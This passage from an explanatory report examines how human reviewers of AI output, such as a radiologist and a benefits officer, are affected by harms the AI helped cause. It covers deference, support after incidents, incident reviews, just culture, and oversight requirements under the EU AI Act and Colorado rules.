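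Experiments on delegation provide some evidence that people shift responsibility to AI. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money between themselves and a recipient, and those who chose to involve an AI gave the recipient significantly less. People who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. So were people who generally cared more about others, perhaps because they would have felt worse about making a selfish choice alone. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI, based on 13 experiments with over 8,000 participants.

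The people dividing money in the experiments could choose whether to involve the AI and could profit from the result, whereas a reviewer such as the benefits officer did not choose the system and gains nothing from a wrong suspension except perhaps some time. The experiments make it plausible that an AI can ease guilt, but they don't show how often reviewers use it that way.

### Defensive reviewing

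A reviewer can protect herself by what she tells herself, but also by reviewing defensively, which means choosing the option that will be easiest to justify later even though she thinks another would be better for the person affected. She might defer to the AI, write a long justification for every override, or pass every difficult case to a supervisor. The evidence is strongest for deference, and much of it comes from judges.

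Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges could already see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail (a sum the defendant must post to leave jail) when the estimated risk was low or moderate. The risk calculation stayed the same. If judges used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should have changed little.

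Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off for high risk. Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the policy began, and adjusted for judges who had probably ignored the risk estimates until they were told to consider them under the policy.

Albright argues that judges risk less by following a recommendation, because if the defendant then commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The data fit this explanation, but they don't record what judges feared, and some may have just wanted to comply with the new policy. The deference was not necessarily bad, since it meant that fewer defendants had to pay to get out of jail.

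Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. This is what one would expect if judges deferred because a visible mistake was riskier for them before the vote.

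Outside the courts, the evidence for defensive deference is thinner. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports early figures in which the overworked job centre clerks overrode the algorithm's category in just under one in 100 cases, partly because they feared repercussions from supervisors. The low rate alone is weak evidence of deference, because clerks would also seldom override a system they agreed with. The "AI penalty" gives radiologists a similar incentive to defer, but nobody appears to have measured how often they act on it in real clinics.

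Training materials obtained by the campaign group Privacy International describe an algorithm that recommends immigration cases to British Home Office staff. Officials had to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. In a reply quoted by the ICO, the British data protection regulator, the Home Office said that staff can accept or reject recommendations and have no targets for either. The rule makes acceptance less work, but that doesn't prove that officials accept recommendations for that reason.

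Asking reviewers for reasons can help a supervisor learn where the system goes wrong. But if reviewers must explain only their disagreements with the system, a wrong acceptance leaves no explanation to examine. The evidence that reviewers volunteer justifications to protect themselves is anecdotal, mainly Parikh and Lexa's remark that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with false flags.

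There is even less evidence on escalation. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites a finding that frontline workers sought a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm when they thought it was wrong. They may have been sensibly consulting a supervisor, or their agency may have required the approval. No study discussed here counts reviewers who escalate everything.

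If reviewers passed every flagged case to their supervisors, the supervisors would soon have the same problem. The reviewer in the earlier worked example gets about six flagged cases a day. If ten such reviewers sent all of theirs to one supervisor, who spent ten minutes on each, she would need almost ten hours a day. She would have to hurry, and she would know less about each case than the person who sent it to her.

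### Does detachment protect the reviewer at other people's expense?

If the radiologist stopped feeling responsible for missed tumours, she might sleep better but look less carefully at scans the program left unmarked. If she felt personally responsible for every miss, she might check more carefully until the strain wore her down. Her employer would then have to choose between her wellbeing and her patients' safety.

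No study appears to have tested this trade-off, which would require measuring felt responsibility, distress and the quality of checking in the same reviewers. The drone experiment reported on felt responsibility and accuracy, but it cannot show whether feeling more responsible makes people check better. In the single-action group, the AI guaranteed a correct choice for the first nine flights, and the other groups did not differ significantly in felt responsibility or accuracy.

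Detachment may not protect reviewers for long. Mensch and Ochasi argue that people who act against their own moral beliefs risk distress later, even if disengagement spares them guilt at the time. Detachment was also linked to later moral distress among Toronto hospital staff, though they were not reviewing AI and may have been detached because of burnout.

Feeling more responsible may not make a reviewer more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. There is suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to highly salient events. A missed tumour is such an event for a radiologist, and guilt over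 it could lead her to report every faint shadow without making her better at telling which ones are tumours.

Her wellbeing and her patients' safety may conflict less if she sees her own part accurately. She can hold herself to reading each scan as carefully as the time allows and still regard the ninety-second limit as the hospital's responsibility. This would give her a reason to keep checking without making her answerable for every miss. That view would be much harder to hold if her managers talked as though she had chosen the limit.

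## What helps a reviewer after harm has occurred?

After a harm, colleagues and managers can make it easier or harder for a reviewer to see her own part in it accurately. Hospitals have tried several ways of helping staff after such events, but no study discussed here tested them on people who review AI output. Most of the evidence concerns doctors and nurses after ordinary medical incidents, so it applies more directly to the radiologist than to the benefits officer.

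### Peer support

In peer support, a trained colleague talks with the reviewer in confidence soon after the event and helps her find further help if she needs it. Susan Scott and colleagues developed the best-known model at the University of Missouri. AHRQ PSNet's *Second Victims* (2019) describes its three tiers. First, colleagues and local leaders with basic training notice who is struggling and check on them. If that isn't enough, a trained peer supporter from a high-risk unit offers one-to-one help. Third, staff who need more get quick access to professional counselling. The programme expected these tiers to meet the needs of about 60%, 30% and 10% of affected staff. These estimates help a hospital decide how many supporters to train, but they don't show that the support works.

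Johns Hopkins Hospital runs a similar programme called Resilience in Stressful Events (RISE), which offers peer support at any hour. More than 80% of participants were satisfied with it, according to *Getting by “With a Little Help From My Friends”*. But participants could be satisfied with the support even if it didn't speed their recovery.

Simms-Ellis, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding ‘second victims’ in healthcare*, reviewed 99 studies of support after patient safety incidents. Only 11 tested whether an intervention worked, eight of them on peer support. Kyriakeli, Tsara and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, reviewed 44 studies, including 11 evaluations of support programmes. The table gives some results from both reviews.

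| What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Staff randomly assigned to peer support or to a control group | No difference in recovery after six months |
| Staff before a Missouri-style programme began, and 3 and 9 months after | No significant change in distress or perceived support |
| Nurses who had used RISE and nurses who had not | Users reported more resilience, but were also more likely to report burnout |
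| Distressed staff in a children's health system who were or were not offered peer support | 63% burnt out if offered it, 75% if not |
| Staff on children's wards before and after a programme began | The share who thought support was adequate rose from 36% to 89% |
| Distress before and after 13 conversations with trained peers in a children's intensive care unit | Distress fell |

Peer support seems to make staff feel that help is available, but it is much less clear whether it helps them recover. The randomised trial is the best evidence on recovery, and both groups recovered equally well. People in the control group presumably still had colleagues to talk to, so the trial may have compared organised support with informal support. The RISE result is also hard to interpret, because exhausted nurses may be the most likely to call.

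Fisher, Djerassi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering unmet needs in healthcare teams*, surveyed 1,842 doctors and nurses at Israeli hospitals. After a harmful event, about 52% wanted to discuss it with a colleague, and 22% wanted an immediate break from the unit. Only 37% of those who answered the question knew that a formal support system existed. Around nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, so these figures may not represent the whole workforce.

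Simms-Ellis and colleagues found that practical help was almost as popular as peer support, but it was not among the five kinds of support staff received most often. Staff wanted rest, lighter duties for a while, and guidance on investigations and on talking to the patient's family. They preferred to request time off themselves, because a manager who sends them home can seem to have lost trust in them. For a reviewer, practical help could include having someone explain the AI system's records.

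Supporting colleagues can be tiring too. *Promoting the Psychological Well-Being of Healthcare Providers* describes a survey in which over 90% of RISE supporters found the role meaningful, but 28% reported burnout from it. A hospital that relies on volunteers should therefore give them time for the work and someone to talk to.

### Why a single debriefing session is a poor choice

Some organisations gather staff soon after a frightening event and ask them to talk through what happened and how they reacted. Jeffrey Mitchell, a psychologist and former firefighter, developed the most widely used version in the 1980s for emergency crews. A session has seven phases, lasts one to three hours, and usually takes place 24 to 72 hours after the event. It is meant to prevent PTSD by letting people hear that their reactions are normal.

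*Revisiting the debriefing debate* (Stileman and Jones, 2023) describes a Cochrane review of 15 randomised trials that found no consistent evidence that a single debriefing session reduced the risk of PTSD symptoms. In two trials with longer follow-up, people who had the session did worse. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises against psychological debriefing for preventing or treating PTSD.

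Defenders of debriefing object that the trials tested a different practice, because many participants were individual patients, such as burns victims, rather than teams who worked together, and some sessions lasted less than an hour. In the two trials that suggested harm, the debriefed people had been more badly injured than those who were not debriefed. Adjusting for injury severity removed the harmful effect in one trial and left it only marginally significant in the other.

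Stileman and Jones looked only at trauma at work and included studies without random assignment, but still found no consistent benefit from debriefing. They also describe an earlier review in which most debriefing-based programmes were followed by milder symptoms. But many people improve without help, so a fall in symptoms is weak evidence that a programme helped unless a comparison group improved less.

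These trials measured PTSD symptoms, so they provide little evidence about guilt or moral distress. They also aren't evidence against a voluntary conversation with a peer or a factual investigation. But they are a good reason not to make a shaken radiologist describe her feelings to a group the next morning.

### Ethics consultation, Schwartz Rounds and resilience training

A peer supporter may comfort a reviewer but be unable to help her decide whether she did wrong or what to do next. In an ethics consultation, someone trained in ethics helps staff work out what they think is wrong, what prevents them from acting on it, and who could change that. This suits moral distress in the narrow sense, and a Polish job adviser could use it to prepare an objection to the ban on overrides. Many welfare offices have no ethics consultant, but someone outside the adviser's line of management could do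 a similar job.

The evidence that interventions reduce moral distress is weak. In *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026) found 32 studies, of which 13 were about education and nine about ethics consultation or group deliberation. They described the research but did not estimate how well the interventions worked, and they note that earlier reviews had not found any single intervention clearly effective.

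*Moral Resilience, Work Environment Impact Moral Injury* (American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, 2026) summarises a survey of 304 intensive care nurses. Those who had taken part in an ethics consultation or received ethics education had about as much moral injury as the others, but they scored higher on moral resilience, the capacity to cope with moral challenges. Consultation may build that capacity, or resilient nurses may be more willing to ask for a consultation. Nurses who often spoke with hospital chaplains had less moral injury, though this was also only a correlation.

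Schwartz Rounds are hour-long meetings where staff from across an organisation talk about the emotional side of their work. *How does attendance at Schwartz Rounds affect veterinary professionals' experience* describes how a few panellists each tell a story on a theme such as "A patient I'll never forget". Two trained facilitators then invite the audience to respond with their own experiences.

In *Engaging Virtually*, a study of 28 online rounds with a total attendance of 2,664, participants returned 557 survey responses. The responses were overwhelmingly positive, and participants mentioned feeling less isolated. People who found the sessions unhelpful may have been less likely to respond. In interviews for *Understanding the Impact of Schwartz Rounds on Pediatric Clinicians' Well-Being*, staff also described feeling less alone but did not think the rounds had made them more resilient.

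Rounds could help a radiologist who thinks she is the only one to have signed a report like hers. They are less suitable in the first weeks, when she may be unable to discuss the case freely and the patient may not yet know what happened. They also aren't intended for investigating why the program left the scan unmarked.

Resilience training teaches people to cope with such events, often before one occurs. Simms-Ellis and colleagues describe a half-day workshop that made staff and trainees more confident about coping with adverse events for at least four to six weeks. The study did not test whether they coped better when an event occurred. *From Research to Practice* reports less stress and emotional exhaustion among nurses in a different programme, also called RISE, but warns that helping individuals is not enough without changes such as adequate staffing.

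### What a review of the event should establish

A reviewer also needs to know what happened. Without an investigation, she can't tell whether she was careless, unlucky or working under a bad rule, and each warrants a different feeling.

Investigators first need to establish what the AI showed at the time. The software may have changed since, so they need the original output, the version, the alert threshold and what appeared on the reviewer's screen. In the nurse's case, they would check whether the score stayed below the threshold or an alert went to the wrong phone.

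The review should also establish what the reviewer could have known. In the radiologist's case, colleagues who don't know the outcome could read the old scan mixed in with others, with the same time and software she had. In the benefits officer's case, investigators could check whether anything in the file pointed to an error in the wage record.

Investigators then need to find which part of the procedure failed, if any did. Repeating the blind reading with more time would help distinguish an error that almost anyone would make from one caused by a quota. Sometimes they will find that no feasible check would have caught the error. They should tell the reviewer so plainly and say how certain they are.

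The incident review should say what will change, who will change it and by when. A promise to "remind staff to be vigilant" would suggest that the reviewer was the problem, even if the rest of the report cleared her.

The closest evidence comes from an evaluation of an incident review framework that combined staff support, family involvement and a search for causes. Kyriakeli and colleagues report that reviews under the framework produced 3.9 recommendations per incident on average, up from 1.9. The share of recommendations with a plan to check that someone had carried them out rose from 65% to 96%. Investigators offered support to staff in all 19 reviews. Independent auditors still rated 61% of the new recommendations as weak. The evaluation had no comparison group and didn't test whether better reviews made staff feel better.

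### Telling the harmed person the truth

The patient should come first. He needs treatment, and he needs to know that an earlier scan may have shown his tumour. This duty doesn't depend on whether telling him helps the radiologist, or on whether anyone was negligent.

An honest explanation to the patient would include how the radiologist, the AI program and the hospital each contributed to the missed finding. If the program left the scan unmarked and the hospital allowed ninety seconds to read it, telling him only that the radiologist missed it would be true but misleading. Saying only that the AI missed it would also mislead him, because the radiologist read the scan herself. If investigators don't yet know why it happened, they can tell him that and arrange a date to talk again.

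Such conversations may be uncommon. In a Romanian survey that Kyriakeli and colleagues describe, only 12.5% of nurses reported telling a patient about an adverse event, although some may never have had one to disclose. Nurses who rated their workplace's safety culture more highly were more likely to have apologised to patients or families. Disclosure can become routine, however. In the reviews under the framework, clinicians offered to explain the incident in 17 of 19 cases and did so in 15.

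Agent-regret gives the reviewer a reason to join a meeting with the patient and apologise, while a manager answers for the program and the time limit. But she should join only if she and the patient both want her to. If the meeting were arranged so that she could feel forgiven, a sick man would be expected to look after her. If he refuses to see her, she could write a letter for him to read if he ever wants to, or help look for other patients with the same kind of missed tumour.

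In the benefits officer's case, an apology without repair would insult the claimant. The agency should restore her money, correct its records and help with the costs of losing her flat. The officer could speed up the repair by writing a clear statement of what the file contained and why he approved the suspension. There is little research on whether taking part in apology or repair helps staff recover, so this advice rests mainly on the moral argument.

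### When leaders say nothing

*Robodebt and the limits of learning* (Casey and Maley, 2025) examines what leaders told staff after a much larger failure. Casey and Maley used freedom of information requests to obtain internal messages from Australia's federal public service. They covered all 113 agencies and the six months after the Royal Commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023.

Three agencies were exempt from the requests. Of the other 110, 60 had communicated with their staff about the report. The remaining 50 had not, except that some had forwarded messages from the centre. Those 50 agencies employed over 45,000 people, more than a quarter of the public service. Some explained that the scandal had nothing to do with their work.

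The central message to all public servants was vague. It included a promise to take the findings seriously but did not state them or mention errors or harm. An employee at the Australian Electoral Commission who had been "super concerned watching Robodebt" asked for an independent ethics adviser. The commissioner replied that he had never seen anything like Robodebt there, and directed staff to another agency.

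Other leaders were more open. Rebecca Skinner, the head of Services Australia, the renamed agency that had run the scheme, told staff, "to all of you, I am deeply sorry". Senior managers there held "Safe to Speak" and "Listen to Learn" sessions to hear what staff had experienced. The industry department told its staff that they had their leaders' backing "not to put your name to anything that is not true". This advice is especially useful for reviewers because their job often includes signing off on decisions.

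Casey and Maley argue that leaders' silence suggests to staff that there is nothing to learn. Someone who had objected to income averaging could also take it to mean that her objection still didn't matter. This is a reasonable inference, but the study measured what leaders communicated, not how staff felt or what they learned. Its requests could also have missed local meetings that left no agency-level record.

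A leader who apologises for ignoring warnings also needs to protect the people who spoke up from the kind of treatment that Jeannie-Marie Blake alleges.

### Does helping the reviewer distract from repair?

Families' objections to the phrase "second victim" are partly about who gets attention. Some clinicians say it does little for staff either. In the opinion piece *The second victim label ignores patient safety reality*, the psychiatrist Lesaca (2026) describes a nurse who makes a medication error while caring for twice the safe number of patients. She needs support, but the more urgent question is why the hospital gave her so many patients. Lesaca thinks the label suits institutions because a counselling brochure costs less than another nurse.

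The research partly supports this objection. Of the 32 interventions that Lang-Illievich and colleagues mapped, 24 acted around the troubling event, seven acted afterwards, and only one tried to remove the cause of moral distress in advance. The count covers only what researchers have evaluated, not everything hospitals do. Even so, the lack of preventive work is striking because the classic cause of moral distress is institutional constraint.

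If the radiologist is sent on a resilience course while her manager keeps the ninety-second limit, she may conclude that the hospital thinks her reaction is the problem. For a Robodebt officer, such a course could have done harm if it had helped her to keep raising unlawful debts without distress.

Lesaca accepts that support matters, so the best reply is that a hospital can help the radiologist today and change the time limit next month. The framework described above did both in the same review. A European research network has also revised the definition of "second victim". The network meant to recognise staff suffering without reducing professionals' liability or the recognition due to the harmed patient, according to da Costa, Pestana and colleagues (2026) in *Repercussions of the second victim phenomenon on health care workers*.

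The two aims are compatible in principle, but they can compete for money and attention. An organisation can check whether its spending on support has come with any change to the work. If ten reviewers seek help over the same quota, whoever sets the quota should hear about the pattern but not the reviewers' names. If the harm is still going on, stopping it should come before teaching anyone to cope. The name is easier to fix, since "affected staff" describes the same people and is less likely to hurt a bereaved family.

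### A missed cancer, from the first day to the sixth month

The radiologist read the scan within the ninety-second limit, the program had not marked it, and she broke no rule. The table sets out a plan her hospital could follow if it wants to respond well, with the reason for each step.

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Offer her a trained peer and a break from reading scans | Evidence that staff want both; mixed evidence that peer support speeds recovery |
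| First day | Do not hold a single-session psychological debriefing | Evidence from randomised trials, mostly outside work |
| First day | Tell the patient what is known | Moral duty |
| First day | Save the program's output, version and settings | Judgement |
| First month | Have colleagues read the old scan without knowing the outcome | Judgement |
| First month | Offer professional treatment if she has lasting symptoms of trauma | Good evidence for treating PTSD; none specific to second victims |
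| First month | Let her join the meeting with the patient if both agree | Judgement |
| Sixth month | Check that the promised changes happened, and tell her and the patient | Judgement; one uncontrolled evaluation of better incident reviews |
| Sixth month | Check whether she has become overcautious | Evidence that defensive practice occurs; judgement about the check |

On the first day, the head of her department tells her about the new scan privately, before she comes across it herself. She decides to stop reading scans for the afternoon, and a colleague takes over. A peer supporter calls her that evening. Nobody assures her yet that she did nothing wrong, because nobody has checked. Another doctor tells the patient that his earlier scan may have shown the tumour and that the hospital is investigating.

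During the first month, investigators mix her patient's scan with 30 others that contain faint tumours and many normal ones. Colleagues given ninety seconds per scan find 40% of the tumours, and those given four minutes find 65%. One of five colleagues finds her patient's tumour in ninety seconds, and three of another five find it in four minutes. The program fails to mark 12 of the other 30 tumours.

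The investigators can now tell the reviewer that most colleagues would probably have missed the tumour under the same time limit. More time would have improved the patient's chances, but nobody can know whether the reviewer would have seen the tumour. She has little reason for guilt and some reason to be angry about the limit. The hospital decides to allow four minutes for patients at high risk of lung cancer, and to re-read their unmarked scans from the past year.

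The patient agrees to meet the reviewer, who explains what she saw and apologises. The medical director explains the time limit and what the hospital now knows about the program. The patient is angry with the director. He asks the reviewer only one question, whether she had felt rushed, and she says yes.

She is sleeping badly by then and keeps picturing the scan. da Costa and colleagues note that acute stress reactions last at most a month and that symptoms lasting longer may be PTSD, so her peer supporter helps her book an assessment. Simms-Ellis and colleagues report that cognitive behavioural therapy works for PTSD in general, but they found no studies of specialist treatment for second victims.

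By the sixth month, the re-reading has found three more tumours, and those patients have started treatment. The department notices that she now sends 9% of her patients for further scans, up from 5% before the event, without finding more cancers. A colleague goes through some of these cases with her, and the rate begins to fall. She still thinks about the patient, especially when she signs a normal report. If she is sleeping and working well, these thoughts may be agent-regret, which doesn't need treatment.

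## What can organisations change before harm occurs?

The hospital in the last example gave its radiologists more time only after they had missed a patient's tumour. It could have tested them on old scans years earlier. Organisations can take many such steps before anyone is harmed, but most address only one of the ways errors get past a careful reviewer.

| What lets the harm through | What could help | What it leaves untouched |
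|---|---|---|
| An error no feasible check would catch | A written statement of what the reviewer answers for | The error itself |
| Too little time per case | Lower caseloads and longer looks at risky cases | A bad rule |
| Fading attention, or too much trust in the AI | First readings without the AI, rotation, local error rates | Pressure to comply |
| A wrong or unlawful rule | Objections that someone must answer | One-off mistakes |
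| A ban on overrides, or fear of making them | Real authority to override | Reviewers' own bad overrides |

Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these measures reduces distress among people who review AI output. The argument for them is based mostly on research about accuracy and on what went wrong in the cases already described.

### Time and caseload

In the worked example, a reviewer who signs 22,000 cases a year misses about 15 serious problems. If her employer splits the work between two reviewers who check just as quickly, each misses seven or eight, and the same number of patients come to harm. Each reviewer has fewer misses to regret, but patients benefit only if the reviewers use the extra time to spend longer on each case.

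Suppose a ninety-second look catches 50% of the problems the AI left unflagged and a four-minute look catches 80%. Taking the longer look at all 20,700 or so unflagged cases would require about 860 more hours a year, roughly half of a full-time job, and catch six or seven more problems, or about 130 hours for each. If half of the unflagged problems lie in an easily recognised fifth of the cases, taking the longer look at only that fifth would require about 170 more hours and catch about three more problems, or some 50 hours for each.

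These figures are invented, but a hospital can measure its own by having colleagues read old scans under two different time limits. The limit also has to hold on busy days, so someone needs the authority to delay routine cases or call in another reader. Delay also harms people, such as claimants at a benefits office who wait longer for their money.

### Authority to override, and objections that need an answer

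UC Davis said its nurses could depart from the sepsis protocol, but Beebe believed that she needed a doctor's approval and risked discipline. Written permission helps only if nurses know about it and trust that their managers won't hold an override against them. If the hospital wants a second opinion first, nurses must be able to get one at any hour. Hart's patient was lucky that a doctor overheard the argument. A hospital could instead name a doctor on each shift who must answer such objections within minutes, although this would interrupt that doctor's other work.

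Managers can also discourage overrides without forbidding them, by asking for reasons only when staff disagree with the system. Requiring a short note on every case would treat agreement and disagreement alike, but even at 15 seconds per note, this would take the reviewer in the worked example about 92 hours a year. Asking for reasons on a random sample of acceptances would take less time.

The main danger is that reviewers will use their authority badly, as they often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. An organisation should therefore follow up on both overrides and acceptances, and respond to honest mistakes with feedback rather than penalties. Sometimes it can't find out who was right. For example, a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come back to court. If an override almost never changes the outcome, offering it may do more harm than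 good, since people in the drone experiment felt responsible whenever they seemed to have a choice.

An override corrects one decision but doesn't change the rule behind it. The benefits officer therefore needs somewhere to send an objection to the rule that lets his agency suspend payments before asking the claimant. Colleen Taylor had this in a sense, since senior officials met her, but she got no binding answer on whether income averaging was lawful.

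Organisations could improve how reviewers raise objections by sending each one to a named person outside the reviewer's line of management, who must reply in writing by a set date. That person should be able to pause a rule if the objection is that it is unlawful or is hurting people now. The organisation should also count objections by subject, since thirty complaints about wage records in a month suggest a fault, even if each would be easy to dismiss on its own.

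Some objections will be mistaken, and answering each one properly takes hours. A pause can also hurt people if it delays payments or turns off a useful alert. There is little evidence of the benefit. The survey of Romanian nurses suggests that feeling safe to speak up helps staff, but it found only correlations. An internal route would probably have failed to stop the Robodebt officials who intentionally misled others. Staff need an outside body, such as an ombudsman, for cases like that.

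### Error rates and first readings without the AI

The radiologist needs to know how often the program misses faint tumours in patients like hers, at her own hospital, so that she can look harder at the kinds of scan where it is weak and worry less about the others. An overall accuracy figure is of little use for this.

Measuring this takes many reviews because serious misses are rare. In the worked example, an audit of 1,000 random unflagged cases would find about one. The hospital would learn more by reviewing the old scans of patients later diagnosed with cancer, though those diagnoses may take years. Publishing the result can help or hurt the defence in a lawsuit. Disclosure made mock jurors more lenient in one of the two radiology stories, but it could also help a patient show that the hospital knew about the problem and did nothing.

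It is hard to predict how the figures would affect the reviewer herself. If she knows that someone in her position misses about 15 problems a year, she may find the next miss easier to understand, or she may dread it.

A hospital can also have her record her own reading before she sees the AI's. This protects her from being swayed by a wrong suggestion, which was a strong effect in the mammogram experiment, and it may count in her favour with a jury. But it takes extra time, and people who have already committed to a reading may reject good advice. A hospital could limit these first readings to the kinds of scan on which the AI does worst.

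The benefits officer can't easily work this way, because he sees only files the system has flagged. His agency could mix in unflagged files and hide the flags, but he would then be investigating people whom nobody suspects, which would burden them.

### Rotation and practice without AI

An organisation can shorten monitoring sessions and alternate them with other work to keep reviewers' attention from fading. Some airports insert images of fake weapons among real baggage scans, which gives screeners more targets to find and immediate feedback. A hospital could similarly insert images of tumours from past cases. But if managers use the results for discipline, reviewers will reasonably regard the test images as surveillance.

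Regular work without the AI may also preserve skill. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall.

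If the AI improves detection, though, patients examined on a day without it get worse care. Practice on old cases avoids this but takes staff away from current cases.

### A statement of what the reviewer answers for

An organisation can write down in advance who is accountable for what. The radiologist might be accountable for reading each scan as carefully as the time allows and for reporting patterns of error she notices. The medical director would be accountable for the time limit and the choice of program, and the vendor for weaknesses it knew about and did not disclose.

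Such a statement could stop a conscientious reviewer from taking on all the responsibility, and it gives an injured patient other people to question. It also takes very little effort to write. If managers can't find a name to put beside the alert threshold, they learn that nobody is clearly responsible for it.

No study discussed here has tested written statements of a reviewer's duties, and such a statement can't bind a court. An employer could also easily abuse one by writing that "the reviewer is responsible for identifying all AI errors". Porter and colleagues' conditions can be used to check the statement, because a duty that the reviewer can't carry out with the time and support she has does not belong in it.

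### Just culture

Just culture is a policy of judging staff by their conduct and the conditions they worked in, not by the outcome. The American safety engineer David Marx popularised a version in health care that separates error, risky conduct and recklessness.

| Conduct | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Error: a slip the person did not intend | Signing the report of the wrong patient | Console her and fix the design that made the slip easy |
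| Risky conduct: a choice whose danger she doesn't see or thinks justified | Skimming unmarked scans because everyone does | Coach her and remove whatever rewards skimming |
| Recklessness: knowingly ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | Signing reports without opening the scans | Discipline may be appropriate |

The British psychologist James Reason popularised a further check, the substitution test. Managers ask whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual makes little sense. The policy therefore takes the rationalist side in the dispute about moral luck. Two radiologists who skim scans equally should get the same response, even if only one misses a tumour.

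A reviewer who followed a bad procedure fits none of the rows, because she did what her employer asked. In a just culture, the organisation should clear her and then apply the same test to whoever wrote the procedure. A manager who set a ninety-second limit without checking its effects probably made a risky choice. One who saw the test results and kept the limit to protect the department's figures comes much closer to recklessness. Sidney Dekker, who studies safety, has objected that the important question is who draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Managers who draw it themselves are unlikely to judge their own conduct unacceptable.

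The compliance officer who knew that averaging produced false debts and raised them anyway is a harder case, because she understood the harm and did not act by mistake. If she objected and her managers ordered her to continue, most of the fault is theirs. But the inquiry into Robodebt officials was right that following the rules does not by itself make conduct ethical, and a just culture should acknowledge this.

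The evidence for just culture is encouraging but weak. Mersey Care, an NHS trust in north-west England, adopted a restorative version, in which managers ask who has suffered and what they need before asking who broke a rule. It reported large falls in suspensions and disciplinary cases. These falls show that managers punished fewer people, which was the aim, but without a comparison group they can't show that patients were safer or staff less distressed. The policy can reduce only the blame that comes from the employer, because patients, newspapers and courts have not agreed to it.

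### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Article 15 requires suppliers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

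Under the EU AI Act, a Polish manager who forbade his advisers to override the system would find it hard to argue that they had the necessary authority. A limit of ninety seconds per case would be harder to challenge, because neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum time. The Act requires that reviewers have "support" but does not define it, so a lawyer would have to argue that it includes time.

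Neither duty applied yet in December 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The postponement covers the part of the Act that contains both articles, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Annex III includes systems that help public authorities grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so this date applies to the benefits officer's system. For AI in products that already need safety approval, which probably includes the radiologist's program, the date is 2 August 2028.

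### What Colorado requires

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* is more specific about the review itself. It covers AI that influences important decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care, public benefits and similar matters. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can request "meaningful human review", to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output's limits and the main factors behind it. She must also consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

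The state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes and explains for recruiters. If a person sees an AI score while making a decision, the rules presume that the score influenced it. An employer can rebut this with evidence that the person independently analysed substantial other information and had "the time reasonably necessary", the authority and the expertise to do so. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews candidates and reads their work samples but also sees their scores. The employer can probably rebut the presumption in that case, but not if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

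These questions about time and authority determine whether the law covers the employer's use of the tool. Reviewers do not gain a right to either, but an employer who wants to stay outside the law now has a reason to provide both. California's rules create a similar incentive. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making. The tool falls outside the rules if a reviewer can interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. A company might therefore value the reviewer mainly because she exempts the tool, which is close to what Green feared.

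Staney notes that Colorado employers can point to decisions that departed from the AI's output. Such decisions are reasonable evidence that staff are free to disagree, but a manager who wants more such evidence might encourage overrides that make decisions worse.

The Colorado attorney general's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would protect the person who conducts a requested review. Where feasible, the reviewer would be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management could not steer the reviewer, and the employer would have to shield them from retaliation. The employer would also have to record when the review took place and the reviewer's reasons for approving or overriding the output. These records would help reveal rushed reviews,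 but they could also become evidence against the reviewer.

The draft also required employers to suspend an unfavourable decision during the review where possible. That might have saved the claimant's flat in the benefits case. But in another example, a shop's system refuses a customer a credit card, and the reviewer only has to check that the system worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the limit. If the limit was unfair, the reviewer would have followed the procedure and left the harm in place. Employers will have to follow the adopted text, which may differ from the draft.

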